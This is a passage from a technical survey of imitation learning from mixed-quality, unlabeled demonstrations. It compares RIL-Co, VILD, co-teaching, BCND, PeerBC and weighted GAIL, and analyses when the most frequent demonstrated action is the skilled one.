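This is because the model treats its two components identically. If a dataset is 30 percent expert and 70 percent non-expert, the theorem applies equally well with the non-experts in the experts' place. Charoenphakdee and colleagues mention the corresponding problem for classifiers, where someone has to flip the classifier's answers if the supposedly positive set contains fewer true positives than the negative one. Without labels, nobody can tell when this is necessary. When Pan and colleagues tested RIL-Co with experts supplying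 on average half or a tenth of the data, it did worse than plain GAIL on five of eight datasets.

### Tests with a majority of experts

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama tested the method on the same four locomotion tasks as BCND, but in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. They trained policies by reinforcement learning with the true reward, then used a well-trained policy as the expert and earlier snapshots as the non-experts. This noise is more realistic than BCND's random actions, because a half-trained policy makes systematic mistakes and visits a different set of states from the expert.

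The nominal noise rate, the share of non-expert data, ran from 0 to 0.4. At the highest setting, non-experts supplied 7,500 of the 17,500 demonstrated pairs, an actual rate of 43 percent, so the expert share was 0.57, fairly close to the limit. With λ = 0.5, the factor in Lemma 1 falls from 0.57 to 0.07 as the learner approaches the expert, so a difference of 0.2 between two classifiers' clean risks shrinks to about 0.014 in the noisy risk. The theory still guarantees the right ranking, but estimating such a small difference takes a lot of data.

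Each method ran five times on each dataset. The learner collected 20 million transitions (steps of its own practice), over a thousand times as many as the largest dataset contained. Because RIL-Co needs this practice and BCND does not, RIL-Co suits tasks with a fast simulator much better than tasks on real hardware.

The comparison included GAIL with the logistic, unhinged and active-passive losses, along with BC, VILD and FAIRL, an adversarial method by Ghasemipour and colleagues that minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. RIL-Co continued to do well as the noise rate rose, while the other methods got significantly worse. At the nominal rate of 0.4, it reached better final performance than the others, and with fewer transitions.

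GAIL with the active-passive loss is the most informative comparison because it is RIL-Co without the pseudo-labels. It also deteriorated as noise increased, as the formula predicts for λ = 0. At the highest noise rate, the learner's behavior should stop improving when its expert part reaches about 57 percent. Since this baseline also used a symmetric loss, RIL-Co's gain must have come largely from adding non-expert demonstrations to the negative class.

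On clean data, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co, probably for two reasons. The first is that when every demonstration comes from an expert, every pseudo-label is wrong. Any pair that a classifier happens to score below zero becomes an example of what to avoid, so the learner loses some correct behavior.

The second reason applies even if the classifiers produce no pseudo-labels. The learner's behavior has half the weight it has in GAIL, so a flexible classifier classifies a pair as non-expert only when the learner produces it more than twice as often as the expert. A policy could therefore leave out up to half of what the expert does and still earn nearly full reward. A user who knew the data were clean could avoid both problems by setting λ close to zero, but in the label-free setting the user does not know this.

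### VILD and noise around the skilled action

VILD, one of the methods in that comparison, makes a much more specific assumption about mistakes. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assume that every demonstrator starts from the same skilled policy. At each step, demonstrator k draws an action a from that policy but executes a noisy version of it,

u ~ N(a, C(k)),

where the covariance C(k) sets the amount of noise. Experts have a small covariance and amateurs a large one. VILD learns the covariances together with a reward function that makes the skilled actions likely, and it trains the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. It also draws more often on the demonstrators with the smallest estimated covariance when it updates the reward, a technique called importance sampling. RIL-Co can work with a single unlabeled pool, whereas VILD's model requires a record of who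 produced each demonstration.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD with ten simulated demonstrators whose noise levels differed. In one dataset, the noise was Gaussian with a fixed size for each demonstrator, as the model assumes. In another, its size changed over time and grew with the size of the action, a pattern researchers have observed in human movement. The table gives the average total reward over the last 100 updates.

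| Task | VILD, fixed noise | GAIL, fixed noise | VILD, varying noise | GAIL, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,559 | 551 | 4,394 | 318 |
| Ant | 3,719 | 209 | 3,396 | 97 |
| Walker2d | 3,470 | 1,410 | 3,115 | 834 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 284 | 4,600 | 203 |

With fixed Gaussian noise, VILD scored higher than all the other methods on the first three tasks. On Humanoid, it beat AIRL, a related adversarial method, only when run without importance sampling (4,840 to 4,274). VILD also ranked the demonstrators accurately by skill. Varying the noise lowered its scores only slightly on most tasks, but each action in that test was still the skilled one plus random noise, so the average of many demonstrations would have been close to the right action.

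Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) use a similar model in *Good Better Best*. They treat an unskilled policy as a skilled one with Gaussian noise added in many small steps. They estimate how many steps separate each demonstrator from the current policy, and discard the demonstrators who are worse than that policy.

The half-trained policies in the RIL-Co experiments do not fit this description, which probably explains why VILD did poorly there. Such a policy may lean too far forward in every stride, and VILD can model this constant error only as random scatter around the skilled action. If most demonstrators made the same error, VILD's estimate of the skilled action would move toward it. VILD would then give those demonstrators a small covariance and treat them as the experts.

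## Ensembles, co-training and discriminators as a check on the learner

Any learner that grades its own data, as VILD does, can mistake a shared error for skill, even if most demonstrators don't make that error. Suppose 60 percent of all drivers brake early at a certain junction, but the dataset contains only five recordings of it. The probability that most of the five show late braking is 0.32. In that case, self-weighting would amplify the mistake of braking late.

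A network's random starting parameters can have the same effect if its first fit happens to lie near a mistake. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* similarly warns that a classifier trained on its own wrong pseudo-labels can become overconfident in them. A second model with different data or different starting parameters will often make different chance errors, so each model can correct some of the other's.

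### Co-training

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the idea of training two models on each other's labels. The task was to classify university web pages with few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Each page has two descriptions, or *views*: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. A page that contains "research interests" probably belongs to a faculty member, and so does a page that someone links to as "my advisor". Co-training fits one classifier to each view, using the labeled pages. Each classifier then labels some of the unlabeled pages, and these become training examples for the other.

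Blum and Mitchell prove that this can work under two main assumptions. Each view alone must be enough to classify every page correctly, and the views must be independent once we know the page's class. Among faculty pages, for example, the wording of the links must not help predict the wording of the page.

Independence makes the errors of one classifier look like random noise to the other. Suppose that pages with "my advisor" in a link are faculty pages 80 percent of the time, and other pages 45 percent of the time. The page-text classifier then receives two contaminated sets, the situation that Charoenphakdee and colleagues studied for symmetric losses. It can learn from them because the first set has a higher share of faculty pages. By the theorem, even a weak initial classifier can lead to arbitrarily high accuracy with unlabeled pages alone, provided that the classifiers can learn despite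 random label noise. But if the two views are always identical, exchanging labels may provide no useful information.

Blum and Mitchell note that, under independence, the unlabeled pages are consistent with the correct labels, with the exact reverse of those labels, and with a single label for every page. Choosing among these requires the weak initial classifier, which is learned from labeled examples. Label-free imitation has no such examples, so it must choose using an assumption about which behavior is common.

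### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, adapted the idea to pictures with wrong labels. Both of their networks see the same pictures and labels, and only their random starting parameters differ. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn the general pattern of the correct labels first and to memorize individual wrong labels later. Early in training, a low loss is therefore a sign that a label is correct. For each batch of 128 pictures, training goes as follows:

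1. Each network computes its loss on every picture.
2. Each network selects a fraction R of the batch, those with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the pictures that the other one selected.

R starts at 1 and falls over the first ten passes through the data to 1 minus the noise rate. With 45 percent wrong labels, each network ends up training on about 70 of the 128 pictures. Because the loss is −log π, the selected pictures are those with the most likely labels. Co-teaching is a form of likelihood weighting with weights of 0 and 1, in which each network trains with the weights the other assigns.

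Han and colleagues compare this to students who exchange exam papers because people find it hard to spot their own mistakes. Their main baseline was self-paced MentorNet, in which a network trains on the examples it selects. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the last row, all mislabeled examples of a given class have the same wrong label.

| Wrong labels | No selection | Own selection (MentorNet) | Exchanged selection (co-teaching) |
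|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uniform | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, uniform | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| 45%, one wrong class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

Under uniform noise, most of the gain comes from selection. The exchange matters much more when the wrong labels agree with one another, which is also the harder case for self-weighting. With the same kind of noise on CIFAR-100, the exchange helped much less, with co-teaching reaching 34.8 percent accuracy and MentorNet 31.6. In both tests the correct label was still the most common, at 55 percent. Han and colleagues say that if more than half the labels are wrong in this way, no method can learn the right ones without additional assumptions.

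Co-teaching also needs an estimate of the noise rate, and its results depend heavily on how much data it drops. On MNIST with 45 percent wrong labels of this kind, accuracy was 66.7 percent when it dropped 22.5 percent of each batch, 87.6 percent when it dropped 45 percent, and 97.9 percent when it dropped about 56 percent. Using a second network raised accuracy by only about 7 points in the same test. In the label-free setting nobody knows the noise rate, and Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee that would help to estimate it.

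The two networks also become more alike during training. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) points out that co-teaching then works much like a single network that selects its own data. Its remedy, Co-teaching+, first keeps only the examples on which the two networks' predictions differ. Each network then picks low-loss examples from these for the other to train on. The low-loss step is necessary because some of these examples also have wrong labels. Han and colleagues had found that an older method, which trained on all the disagreements, was no better at finding correct labels than training on the whole dataset.

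### Co-pseudo-labeling in RIL-Co

RIL-Co needs examples of non-expert behavior, but nobody has labeled any. The simplest solution, which Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama call RIL-P, would be a single classifier that scores all the demonstrations and adds the lowest-scoring ones to its own negative class. If the classifier scores an expert pair below zero by accident, it trains on that pair as a negative example, which lowers the score further and makes the classifier more likely to select the pair again.

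RIL-Co instead splits the demonstrations into disjoint halves, D₁ and D₂, and trains a classifier on each. The classifier g₁ minimizes

½ · avg over D₁ of ℓ(g₁) + (λ/2) · avg over P₁ of ℓ(−g₁) + ((1 − λ)/2) · avg over B of ℓ(−g₁),

where B is the learner's recent behavior and P₁ contains pairs from D₂ that g₂ scored below zero. The objective for g₂ is the same with the indices exchanged. The policy's reward comes from g₁ alone, so g₂ serves only to supply it with pseudo-labels.

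If g₂ gives an expert pair in D₂ a negative score by accident, the pair becomes a negative example for g₁ but remains a positive example for g₂, like everything else in D₂. The error can return to g₂ only if g₁ learns from it to give similar pairs in D₁ negative scores, and those pairs then enter P₂.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama draw 640 pairs from each half and keep at most the 128 with the lowest scores. They do this because those pairs lie farthest from the boundary between the classes, and because accepting less certain pairs would require much larger batches. In their noisiest dataset, about 274 of the 640 pairs would come from non-experts, so a classifier that ranked the pairs reasonably well could select 128 without including an expert pair.

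On the same four locomotion tasks and noise rates as before, RIL-Co with the symmetric active-passive loss reached better final performance and needed less practice than either RIL-P or a version of RIL-Co with the non-symmetric logistic loss. Both the symmetric loss and the exchange of labels therefore seem to matter. However, RIL-P differs from RIL-Co in two ways, since it has one network and trains that network on undivided data. The comparison does not show which difference explains RIL-P's worse results.

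Exchanging pseudo-labels does not help when the data is clean, because every pseudo-label is then wrong, whichever classifier produced it. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama suggest starting with λ = 0, which makes the method the same as GAIL, and gradually raising it to 0.5. This would also keep the pseudo-labels out of training while the classifiers are still close to their random initialization.

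### Averaging and weighting in BCND

BCND checks the learner with an ensemble of five policies, whose average sets the weights and serves as the final policy. To measure what each use contributes, Sasaki and Yamashina varied how many policies set the weights and how many were averaged into the final policy. The demonstrations consisted of 50,000 pairs with random mistakes. The table gives the mean return over three runs, where 1 is the expert's level.

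| Final policies | Policies that set the weights | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (BC) | 0.149 | 0.305 | 0.258 | 0.071 | 0.196 |
| 5 | none (BC) | 0.664 | 0.459 | 0.352 | 0.279 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.281 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.903 | 1.057 | 0.602 | 0.345 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.517 | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.414 | 0.654 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.995 | 1.058 | 0.573 | 0.364 | 0.747 |

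Averaging without weights raises the overall score by 0.24, and weighting without averaging raises it by 0.17. Averaging appears more effective only because of Ant. On the other three tasks, weighting with a single policy did as well as or slightly better than averaging five cloned policies. The two together raise the score by 0.55, more than the sum of their separate effects.

The variation between runs suggests why ensembling and self-weighting work well together. The standard deviation for a single cloned policy was at most 0.017 on any task. For a single self-weighted policy it was between 0.18 and 0.31, as large as some of the scores, as we would expect if self-weighting amplifies chance differences between training runs. When five policies set the weights for one final policy, the standard deviation fell below 0.1 on every task and the average score rose from 0.366 to 0.654. Three runs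 are too few to measure the spread precisely, but the difference is large and appears on all four tasks.

Using an ensemble for only the weights or only the final policy worked nearly as well as using ensembles for both. With five final policies, computing the weights with five policies instead of one raised the score by only 0.016 on average, and slightly lowered it on Hopper. On Hopper and Walker2d, weights from five policies and a single final policy gave the best result.

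Averaging helps less when the models' errors are more similar. If the errors of K models have equal variance and a correlation of c between any two models, averaging multiplies the variance by c + (1 − c)/K. For five models, this factor is 0.2 if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.6 if the correlation is 0.5. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share, which fits the earlier finding that an ensemble of plain cloned policies gained little from more data. The mistakes in this ablation were random, so the weights could remove much of that shared error.

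### Peer loss

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, treat the noisy demonstrator itself as the second agent, or "peer". Their method, PeerBC, rewards a policy for agreeing with the demonstrated actions but subtracts the agreement it would get if someone shuffled those actions among the states. For each pair (s_i, a_i), it draws a state s_j and an action a_k from two other random pairs and maximizes the average of

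log π(a_i|s_i) − ξ · log π(a_k|s_j),

where ξ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the demonstrated actions in four states are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A policy that always chooses 1 agrees with 75 percent of them, but it would agree with 75 percent after shuffling too, so with ξ = 1 its net agreement is zero. A policy that memorizes all four actions has a net agreement of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Wang, Guo and colleagues use this case to show that the penalty reduces the reward for memorizing. Even so, no other choice of actions scores higher in this example.

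The effect is clearer if we average over the random draws. In state s, the policy then maximizes

Σ [p(a|s) − ξ · p̄(a)] · log π(a|s), summed over actions,

where p̄(a) is the action's share of the whole dataset. PeerBC therefore favors actions that are more common in this state than elsewhere, while self-weighting favors actions that are common in this state.

This difference can rescue a skilled action that is in the minority. Suppose half of the recorded states are approaches to a stop line, where drivers should brake, and half are open road, where they should not. The drivers brake on only 40 percent of the approaches and needlessly on 10 percent of the open road, so braking makes up 25 percent of all actions. Self-weighting would learn never to brake. With ξ = 1, the bracket for braking is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 near a stop line and 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on the open road, so PeerBC learns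 to brake in the right places. (With the logarithm, a negative bracket lets the objective grow without limit as π approaches zero, which an implementation has to prevent.)

Wang, Guo and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for two actions and the 0–1 loss. The two error rates, here 0.6 and 0.1, must sum to less than 1. With 10,000 independent demonstrations, error rates of 0.2 each and ξ = 1, the learned policy disagrees with the expert in at most 9 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. The proof assumes that the skilled policy always takes the same action in a given state and that the error rates depend only on that action. If one stop line is hard to see and only 20 percent of drivers brake there, the second assumption fails, the bracket becomes negative and the policy drives through.

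In tests on four Atari games, the demonstrators were agents whose training had stopped at 70 to 90 percent of full performance. With ξ = 0.5, PeerBC scored on average 19.5 percent above its demonstrators, while BC scored 6.6 percent below them. With ξ = 1, however, PeerBC's score on Freeway fell to 8.9, compared with 22.0 for BC. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may come from the penalty's bias against spread-out policies, which helps when the right policy is deterministic. Sampling a cloned policy at a lower temperature might produce part of the gain too.

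PeerCT, a co-training version, uses two learners. Each sees only part of the state, and each labels the states the other visited with the actions it would have taken there. The learners train on these labels, with the peer penalty, and on the task's real reward, so PeerCT falls outside the label-free setting. On Breakout, one of the learners scored 148 alone, 108 with an earlier co-training method, CoPiEr, and 264 with PeerCT. On Pong, the scores were 17.8, 16.8 and 20.5. Training on another learner's labels can thus lower the score when that learner is also poor, and the penalty may limit the damage by discounting labels that agree only by chance.

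### Weighted GAIL

A discriminator is a different sort of second model, since it compares the demonstrations with what the learner actually does. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, combine its output D(s, a) with the policy's likelihood to get the weight

w(s, a) = [ (1/D(s, a) − 1) · π(a|s) ]^(1/(β+1)),

where β is a positive constant. As in GAIL, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner. With β = 1, a demonstrated pair with D = 0.2 and π = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.41. If the policy gives the action only 0.05, the weight falls to 0.45.

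The derivation goes as follows.

1. Multiplying the demonstrations' part of the GAIL objective by w has the same effect as changing the data distribution to w times its original value. The weights therefore define a new policy for the learner to match.
2. This new policy should earn more than the demonstrators without moving too far from them. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward it leads to than the demonstrators' average choice in that state. Maximizing the expected advantage minus β times a Kullback–Leibler penalty gives a policy proportional to p(a|s) · exp(A/β), so the ideal weight is exp(A/β).
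3. The reward is unknown, and so is A. Wang, Xu and colleagues replace it with log p(a|s), citing earlier work on adversarial imitation. It follows that p = w^β.
4. The best discriminator for the weighted problem is D = π / (π + w · p), which now equals π / (π + w^(β+1)). Solving for w gives the formula.

Step 3 uses an action's frequency in place of its value. This is reasonable for a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, but when the data are mixed, the more frequent actions may not be the more skilled ones.

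The policy's likelihood also disappears from the weight if the discriminator is exactly optimal. Then (1/D − 1) · π equals w · p, and the formula settles at w = p^(1/β). The learner's target is then proportional to p^(1+1/β), which for β = 1 is p², the same as the second round of BCND. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the target as a lower-temperature version of the demonstrators' policy. At the other extreme, an untrained discriminator that outputs one half for every pair gives w = π^(1/(β+1)), so the weight still depends on the policy's own likelihood. The discriminator therefore corrects for that dependence only to the extent that it is accurate.

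GAIL does not normally train its discriminator to the optimum, because the policy and the discriminator have to improve together. Early in training, however, the discriminator tends to overpower the policy and should be close to optimal, and Wang, Xu and colleagues rely on this. They begin with a warm-up in which every weight is 1, then alternate between estimating weights and training the policy, and stop updating the weights early. The warm-up is also meant to bring the learner into roughly the same states as the demonstrators, because the formula compares only action probabilities and would give distorted weights if the learner and demonstrators visited a state at different rates.

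They tested the method on the four MuJoCo locomotion tasks. Half the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy and half from an early checkpoint of the same training run. The table gives the distance the simulated body covered. 2IWIL also received approximate confidence scores based on each checkpoint's reward.

| Task | Weighted GAIL | GAIL | BC | 2IWIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
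| Ant | 182.0 | 113.6 | 135.8 | 130.1 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 190.2 | 85.3 | 118.2 | 85.9 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.1 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 14.5 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 18.6 |

When a second unfinished checkpoint replaced the fully trained policy, the gains were smaller, and on Walker2d weighted GAIL did worse than GAIL. The policy's likelihood does contribute in practice. Removing it and weighting by 1/D alone reduced the distance on Ant from 182.0 to 155.9 in the easier test and from 111.8 to 82.5 in the harder one, where plain GAIL reached 84.5.

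In another test, three checkpoints each supplied a third of the data. The average weights on Ant were 0.007 for the earliest, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the fully trained policy, so the method ranked the checkpoints correctly without labels. On Ant it also beat GAIL when only a quarter of the data was optimal, but both failed when only an eighth was.

For continuous actions, the weight depends on density rather than just frequency, which may explain how the method can succeed when only a quarter of the demonstrations are good. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that optimal demonstrations tend to cluster, while mistakes often differ from one another. Policies also usually become less random as reinforcement learning proceeds. If the trained policy's standard deviation were half that of the early checkpoint in each of Ant's eight action dimensions, its peak density would be 256 times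 as high, more than enough to offset being outnumbered three to one. Skilled demonstrators would not have this advantage over human novices who repeat the same bad habit.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested weighted GAIL on five Atari games, using demonstrations from two checkpoints. They describe the improvement over GAIL as minor in four games and found none in the fifth. In Pong, weighted GAIL scored −6.0, GAIL −6.7 and the expert 21.

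### Chance errors and shared errors

Suppose a second model learns from five more recordings of the junction where 60 percent of drivers brake early. The probability that late braking is the majority in both samples is 0.10, compared with 0.32 for one sample. The two majorities differ in 43 percent of cases, which is a sign that neither is safe to amplify. Dividing the recordings between two models adds no information, since a single model with all ten would favor early braking 73 percent of the time, counting half of the ties. But the second model can interrupt the feedback before the first locks in a majority that arose by chance.

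If only 45 percent of drivers brake early and each model has 1,000 recordings, the probability that both samples favor late braking is above 99 percent. Two classifiers trained on separate halves, five policies trained on separate fifths or a discriminator trained on the whole dataset would all learn from data that mostly shows late braking, and more data would only make them more likely to agree. Different views of the state would not help either, because the mistake is in the recorded action, which is the same whichever sensors are used. Peer loss can sometimes recover the minority action, but it does so by comparing states, and it requires demonstrators' error rates to be the same in every state.

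## When the most frequent behavior is the skilled one

RIL-Co requires experts to supply more than half of the data (an expert share α above 0.5), while BCND requires the skilled action to be the mode in each state. Either condition can hold without the other, but people often treat them as one. Sojib and colleagues, for example, describe BCND as assuming that most of the data are good.

### A majority overall and a mode in each state

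The expert share is an average over the whole dataset, so experts can supply most of the data overall but only a minority in a particular state. Suppose 60 skilled operators pick up a nut at the first attempt, while 40 novices each need five attempts, always with the same poor grip. If every recording contains 49 other steps, the skilled operators supply 58 percent of all state-action pairs. In the state where the gripper hovers over the nut, they supply only 60 of the 260 pairs, or 23 percent.

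Even within one state, a majority is neither necessary nor sufficient. Let β be the skilled share of the pairs recorded in that state. Let c be the fraction of skilled pairs that contain the most popular skilled action, and e the fraction of unskilled pairs that contain the most popular mistake. If the skilled actions and the mistakes do not overlap, the mode is a skilled action when βc > (1 − β)e, which means

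β > e / (c + e).

This threshold is one half only if the two groups are equally concentrated. Three examples show how far it can move.

- **Scattered mistakes.** The skilled action makes up 40 percent of the recordings, and six different mistakes make up 10 percent each. The threshold is 14 percent, so the skilled action is the mode although most of the data are bad.
- **Several good actions.** Skilled people supply 60 percent of the recordings but split evenly among three equally good actions, at 20 percent each. The other 40 percent all show one mediocre action. The threshold is 75 percent, so the mode is mediocre.
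- **A narrow habit.** Actions are continuous. Skilled actions have a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while mediocre ones, centered some distance away, have a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The skilled peak has a density of about 0.56 and the mediocre peak about 1.20.

Since round m of self-weighting turns p(a|s) into p(a|s)^m for a flexible policy, the total probability of skilled behavior changes as follows.

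| Round | Scattered mistakes | Several good actions | A narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain BC) | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 52% |
| 3 | 91% | 27% | 34% |
| 4 | 98% | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 9% | 10% |

When there are several good actions, a plain cloned policy behaves well 60 percent of the time, but after five rounds it takes the mediocre action 91 percent of the time. A policy limited to a single Gaussian might avoid this because its first fit lies closer to the good actions, which form the larger group.

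When skilled people make different choices because each has a personal style, knowing who produced each example can help. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess model that has a separate component for each of several grandmasters and routes between them. It reports that the model beat versions of the same size whose components had trained on randomly shuffled games. Without labels, the learner would have to work out for itself which examples belong together.

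With continuous actions, the location of the highest peak also depends on the scale used to record the action. Suppose the mediocre actions in the last example center on 1 and the skilled ones on 3. If the recordings store the logarithm of the action instead, the density at each action is multiplied by that action's value. The skilled peak rises to about 1.70 while the mediocre one stays at about 1.20, so the mode is now skilled even though the demonstrators' behavior is the same.

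### The same condition for a noisy expert

Sriraman and colleagues reach the same inequality by another route. In their model, an expert gives the skilled action except that, with probability η, a corruption distribution ν picks the action instead. Let α′ be an upper limit on η, and let ρ be the highest probability that ν can give to any one action. Their guarantee requires

(1 + ρ) α′ < 1.

The skilled action then has probability at least 1 − α′, and any particular mistake has probability at most α′ρ, so the condition ensures that the skilled action is the most frequent one. This matches the threshold above with β = 1 − α′, c = 1 and e = ρ. If all corrupted answers are the same mistake, ρ is 1 and α′ must be below one half. If they are spread evenly over six mistakes, α′ must only be below about 86 percent.

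The theorem does not cover self-weighting, or any other method that learns only from recordings. It covers NAILGUN, an online algorithm that can query the noisy expert while it practises:

1. Start with a finite set of candidate policies, all with equal weight.
2. In each round, act in the environment by taking, in every state, the action with the most total weight behind it.
3. Query the noisy expert once in each state along the way.
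4. Multiply a candidate's weight by r = √((1 − α′)/(α′ρ)) for each state in which it agrees with the expert's answer.
5. After n rounds, return the combined policy from one round, chosen at random.

With the six scattered mistakes, r is 2. Suppose a candidate chooses one of those mistakes in a state the algorithm visits. With probability 0.4, the expert gives the skilled action, which halves the candidate's weight relative to the correct policy's. With probability 0.1, the expert gives the same mistake as the candidate, which doubles the relative weight. On average, the relative weight falls by a tenth.

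The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with 1/(1 − α′(1 + ρ))², but does not depend on the length of the task. If the same 60 percent corruption were spread over two mistakes instead of six, the margin 1 − α′(1 + ρ) would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, and the bound would require nine times as many rounds. A lower bound in the same paper depends on the margin in the same way. The theorem also assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, which excludes the example with several good actions.

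The results are much worse for recordings. Even a learner that knows η and ν exactly can need a number of recordings that grows as (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps. At η = 0.05, this factor is 13 for 50 steps and about 28,500 for 200. The proof relies on tasks in which one mistake prevents the demonstrator from reaching the only informative state. A mistake does less harm in many real tasks, but the result shows that even if the most frequent action in a state is the correct one, this is of little use when the recordings rarely reach that state.

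The same paper illustrates this with an experiment in which small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher corrupted each token with probability 0.2 until its first error, then corrupted every later token. Behavioral cloning learned nothing, even though the correct token was the most common one at every point before the first error. Two online methods based on the paper's theory reached perfect accuracy.

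### When the mode beats every demonstrator

If the skilled action is the most frequent one in every state the learner visits, a fully sharpened policy makes no mistakes and beats any demonstrator who sometimes makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a jury voting between two options. If the jurors are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1.

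List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove that the most popular option becomes more likely to be correct as the number of voters grows, as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With more than two options, this condition can hold even if each voter is right less than half the time. Suppose voters choose the right option with probability 0.4 and three wrong ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The right option wins outright with probability 0.51 among 11 voters, 0.87 among 101 and 0.998 among 601. If we treat recorded actions as votes, these figures suggest how many actions we need to record in a state before the most frequent one is reliable.

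A group's most frequent action can also be right in every situation when each member is right only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues prove this for demonstrators who are skilled in different situations and act at random in the rest. For example, if five drivers each handle a different fifth of all situations perfectly and otherwise guess among four actions, each driver is right 40 percent of the time. In any situation, one driver knows the right action and the other four guess, so as a group they choose the right action 40 percent of the time and each wrong action 20 percent. A cloned policy is therefore also right 40 percent of the time, but a policy that always takes the most frequent action is always right.

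The chess experiments fit this account fairly well. Zhang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate only from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, but in some positions the gain exceeded 5 percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote should help most at those moments.

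Zhang and colleagues also try to explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. In support, they found that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, because most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once. Lower variation is also ambiguous evidence, because players may agree on a bad move as well as a good one.

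Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent errors more directly. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each simulated expert a copy with errors independent of the other experts' errors. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on text from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20 percent of the facts. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80 percent of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

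The same paper describes another way to beat every demonstrator, which does not require scattered errors. People may supply more data on the subjects they know best. For two demonstrators a and b, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards in a state, and g_a and g_b their shares of the data there. A cloned policy earns g_a r_a + g_b r_b, which equals

(r_a + r_b)/2 + (g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b)/2.

Abreu and colleagues show that a policy can beat both demonstrators only if the average of (g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b) over the test states is positive. A positive value does not guarantee this, since a small one lifts the policy above the demonstrators' average but not above the better demonstrator.

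Suppose one driver is always right on motorways and always wrong in town, and another is always right in town and always wrong on motorways. On a test split equally between the two kinds of road, each driver is right half the time. If each supplies 90 percent of the data for the roads they know, a cloned policy is right 90 percent of the time, and a sharpened policy is right every time. In Zhang and colleagues' model, plain copying could not beat the best demonstrator because every demonstrator was equally likely to supply the data in any state.

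### Shared habits, shortcuts and rare states

Now suppose the five drivers all make the same mistake outside their own fifth of situations, instead of guessing. Each driver is right 20 percent of the time, and so is a cloned policy. But in every situation, four of the five drivers choose the same wrong action, so a policy that always chooses the most common action is never right.

Demonstrators who have never met can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that lead voters to make the same mistakes, including misleading evidence, shared concepts and distractions such as noise or heat. For robot operators, a common cause might be a poor camera angle, a badly placed lever or flawed instructions.

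These common causes put the jury theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, in conflict. Voters' errors may be independent once we hold fixed everything the voters share. But for some questions, what they share is misleading, so most of them will be wrong, and adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Competence on average is therefore not enough to make the skilled action the most frequent one in every state.

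In a task with many steps, one such state can cancel the gains from sharpening at all the others. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. On 19 steps, demonstrators make scattered mistakes 5 percent of the time, and on the remaining step, 60 percent of them make the same mistake. The demonstrators and a policy that copies them exactly are both right on 92 percent of steps and complete 15 percent of their runs. A fully sharpened policy makes only the shared mistake, but makes it every time, so it is right on 95 percent of steps and never completes the task.

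Shortcuts are likely to produce identical mistakes, because leaving out a step often results in exactly the same recorded action every time. For example, a careful driver looks in the mirror for longer or shorter depending on the traffic, while a careless one doesn't look at all. With continuous actions, the identical recordings form a narrow spike like the one in the third worked example.

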